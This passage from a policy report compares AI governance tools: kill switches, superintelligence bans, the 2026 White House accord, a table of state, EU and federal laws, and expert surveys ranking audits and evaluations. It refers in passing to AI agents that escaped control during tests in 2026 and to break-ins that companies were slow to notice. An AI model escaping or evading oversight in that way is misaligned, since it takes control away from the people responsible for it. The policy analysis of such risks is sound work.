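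Kennedy's bill would instead require advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by the company. According to Anews, Paul objected that the rule was too open-ended and might affect medical software and search engines. Kennedy rejected Paul's offer of a committee to study the risks, because another study could delay action. A switch would be useful if a model escaped control and everyone agreed that it had. But OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests after the June alert and decided not to. The ability to stop a model isn't enough if those in charge misjudge the danger.

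Other campaigners want a ban on developing superintelligence. A public statement in October 2025, signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for one to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. A ban doesn't depend on tests that can recognise a safe superintelligence, but officials would have to define superintelligence before anybody had built it and find some way to discover secret projects at home and abroad. Insiders might be the best source of evidence about such projects, so even a ban would probably need whistleblower protection.

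The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at the other extreme. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord took effect without an act of Congress, and companies can adapt it as they learn. However, nobody can enforce it in court, and a company may choose a lenient auditor. A public promise may have some legal force if the company misleads investors about keeping it, because employees could then report possible fraud.

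The table compares the main provisions of these laws and proposals. A dash means that none of the provisions discussed here uses that tool.

| Law or proposal, date and enforcer | Insider disclosure | Evaluation | Audit | Inspection | Liability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California; since January 2026; state Attorney General | Protects safety staff, and anyone who reports a breach of the law | Company reports its own tests | — | — | — | — |
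| RAISE Act, New York; from January 2027; state authorities | Relies on general state law | Company describes its own tests | — | Oversight office | — | — |
| SB 315, Illinois; audits from 2028; state authorities | Relies on general state law | — | Annual | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act; enforcement powers since August 2026; European Commission | Protects reports of breaches, including by contractors | Required for models with systemic risk | — | Commission can demand documents and access | Separate product-liability directive | No permit, but the Commission can withdraw a model |
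| AI Whistleblower Protection Act; pending | Protects reports of violations and serious lawful dangers | — | — | — | — | — |
| Great American AI Act; draft, June 2026 | Protects reports of violations of federal AI law | — | By licensed IVOs | — | IVOs immune | IVOs only |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced; pending; Commerce Department and attorneys general | Confidential channel, no protection | By outside assessors under the framework | Annual, plus IVO reports every six months | Officials can order extra assessments | IVOs mostly immune | IVOs only; developers register; emergency halts |
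| White House accord; September 2026; no enforcer | — | — | Voluntary | — | — | — |

### How experts rank the tools

Experts seem to give more weight to outside testing than American legislators have. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks, or discrimination and bias. Three measures stood out, and whistleblower protection was not among them. The three were incident reports combined with sharing security information, third-party audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas, and more than 40 per cent included each in their preferred combination.

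An earlier survey also found strong support for testing. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) contacted 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party audits of their models. But this agreement doesn't show how these practices compare with the alternatives, and companies could adopt most of the practices in the survey without a new law.

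Both surveys measure opinion, and neither used a random sample. Even with a random sample of 76 experts, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Many of the experts work in fields that study or carry out evaluations, and probably know the strengths of evaluations better than those of employment law. The first survey asked about reducing risk rather than detecting it. An audit before release can do both, while whistleblower protection reduces risk only if it deters managers or someone acts on a report.

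The surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026. Experts asked today might put more weight on monitoring models inside the company, since testing before release would not have stopped agents that escaped during the tests. They might also have more doubts about incident reporting, their favourite measure in 2024, because a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI and Anthropic took much longer to notice the break-ins than to report them.
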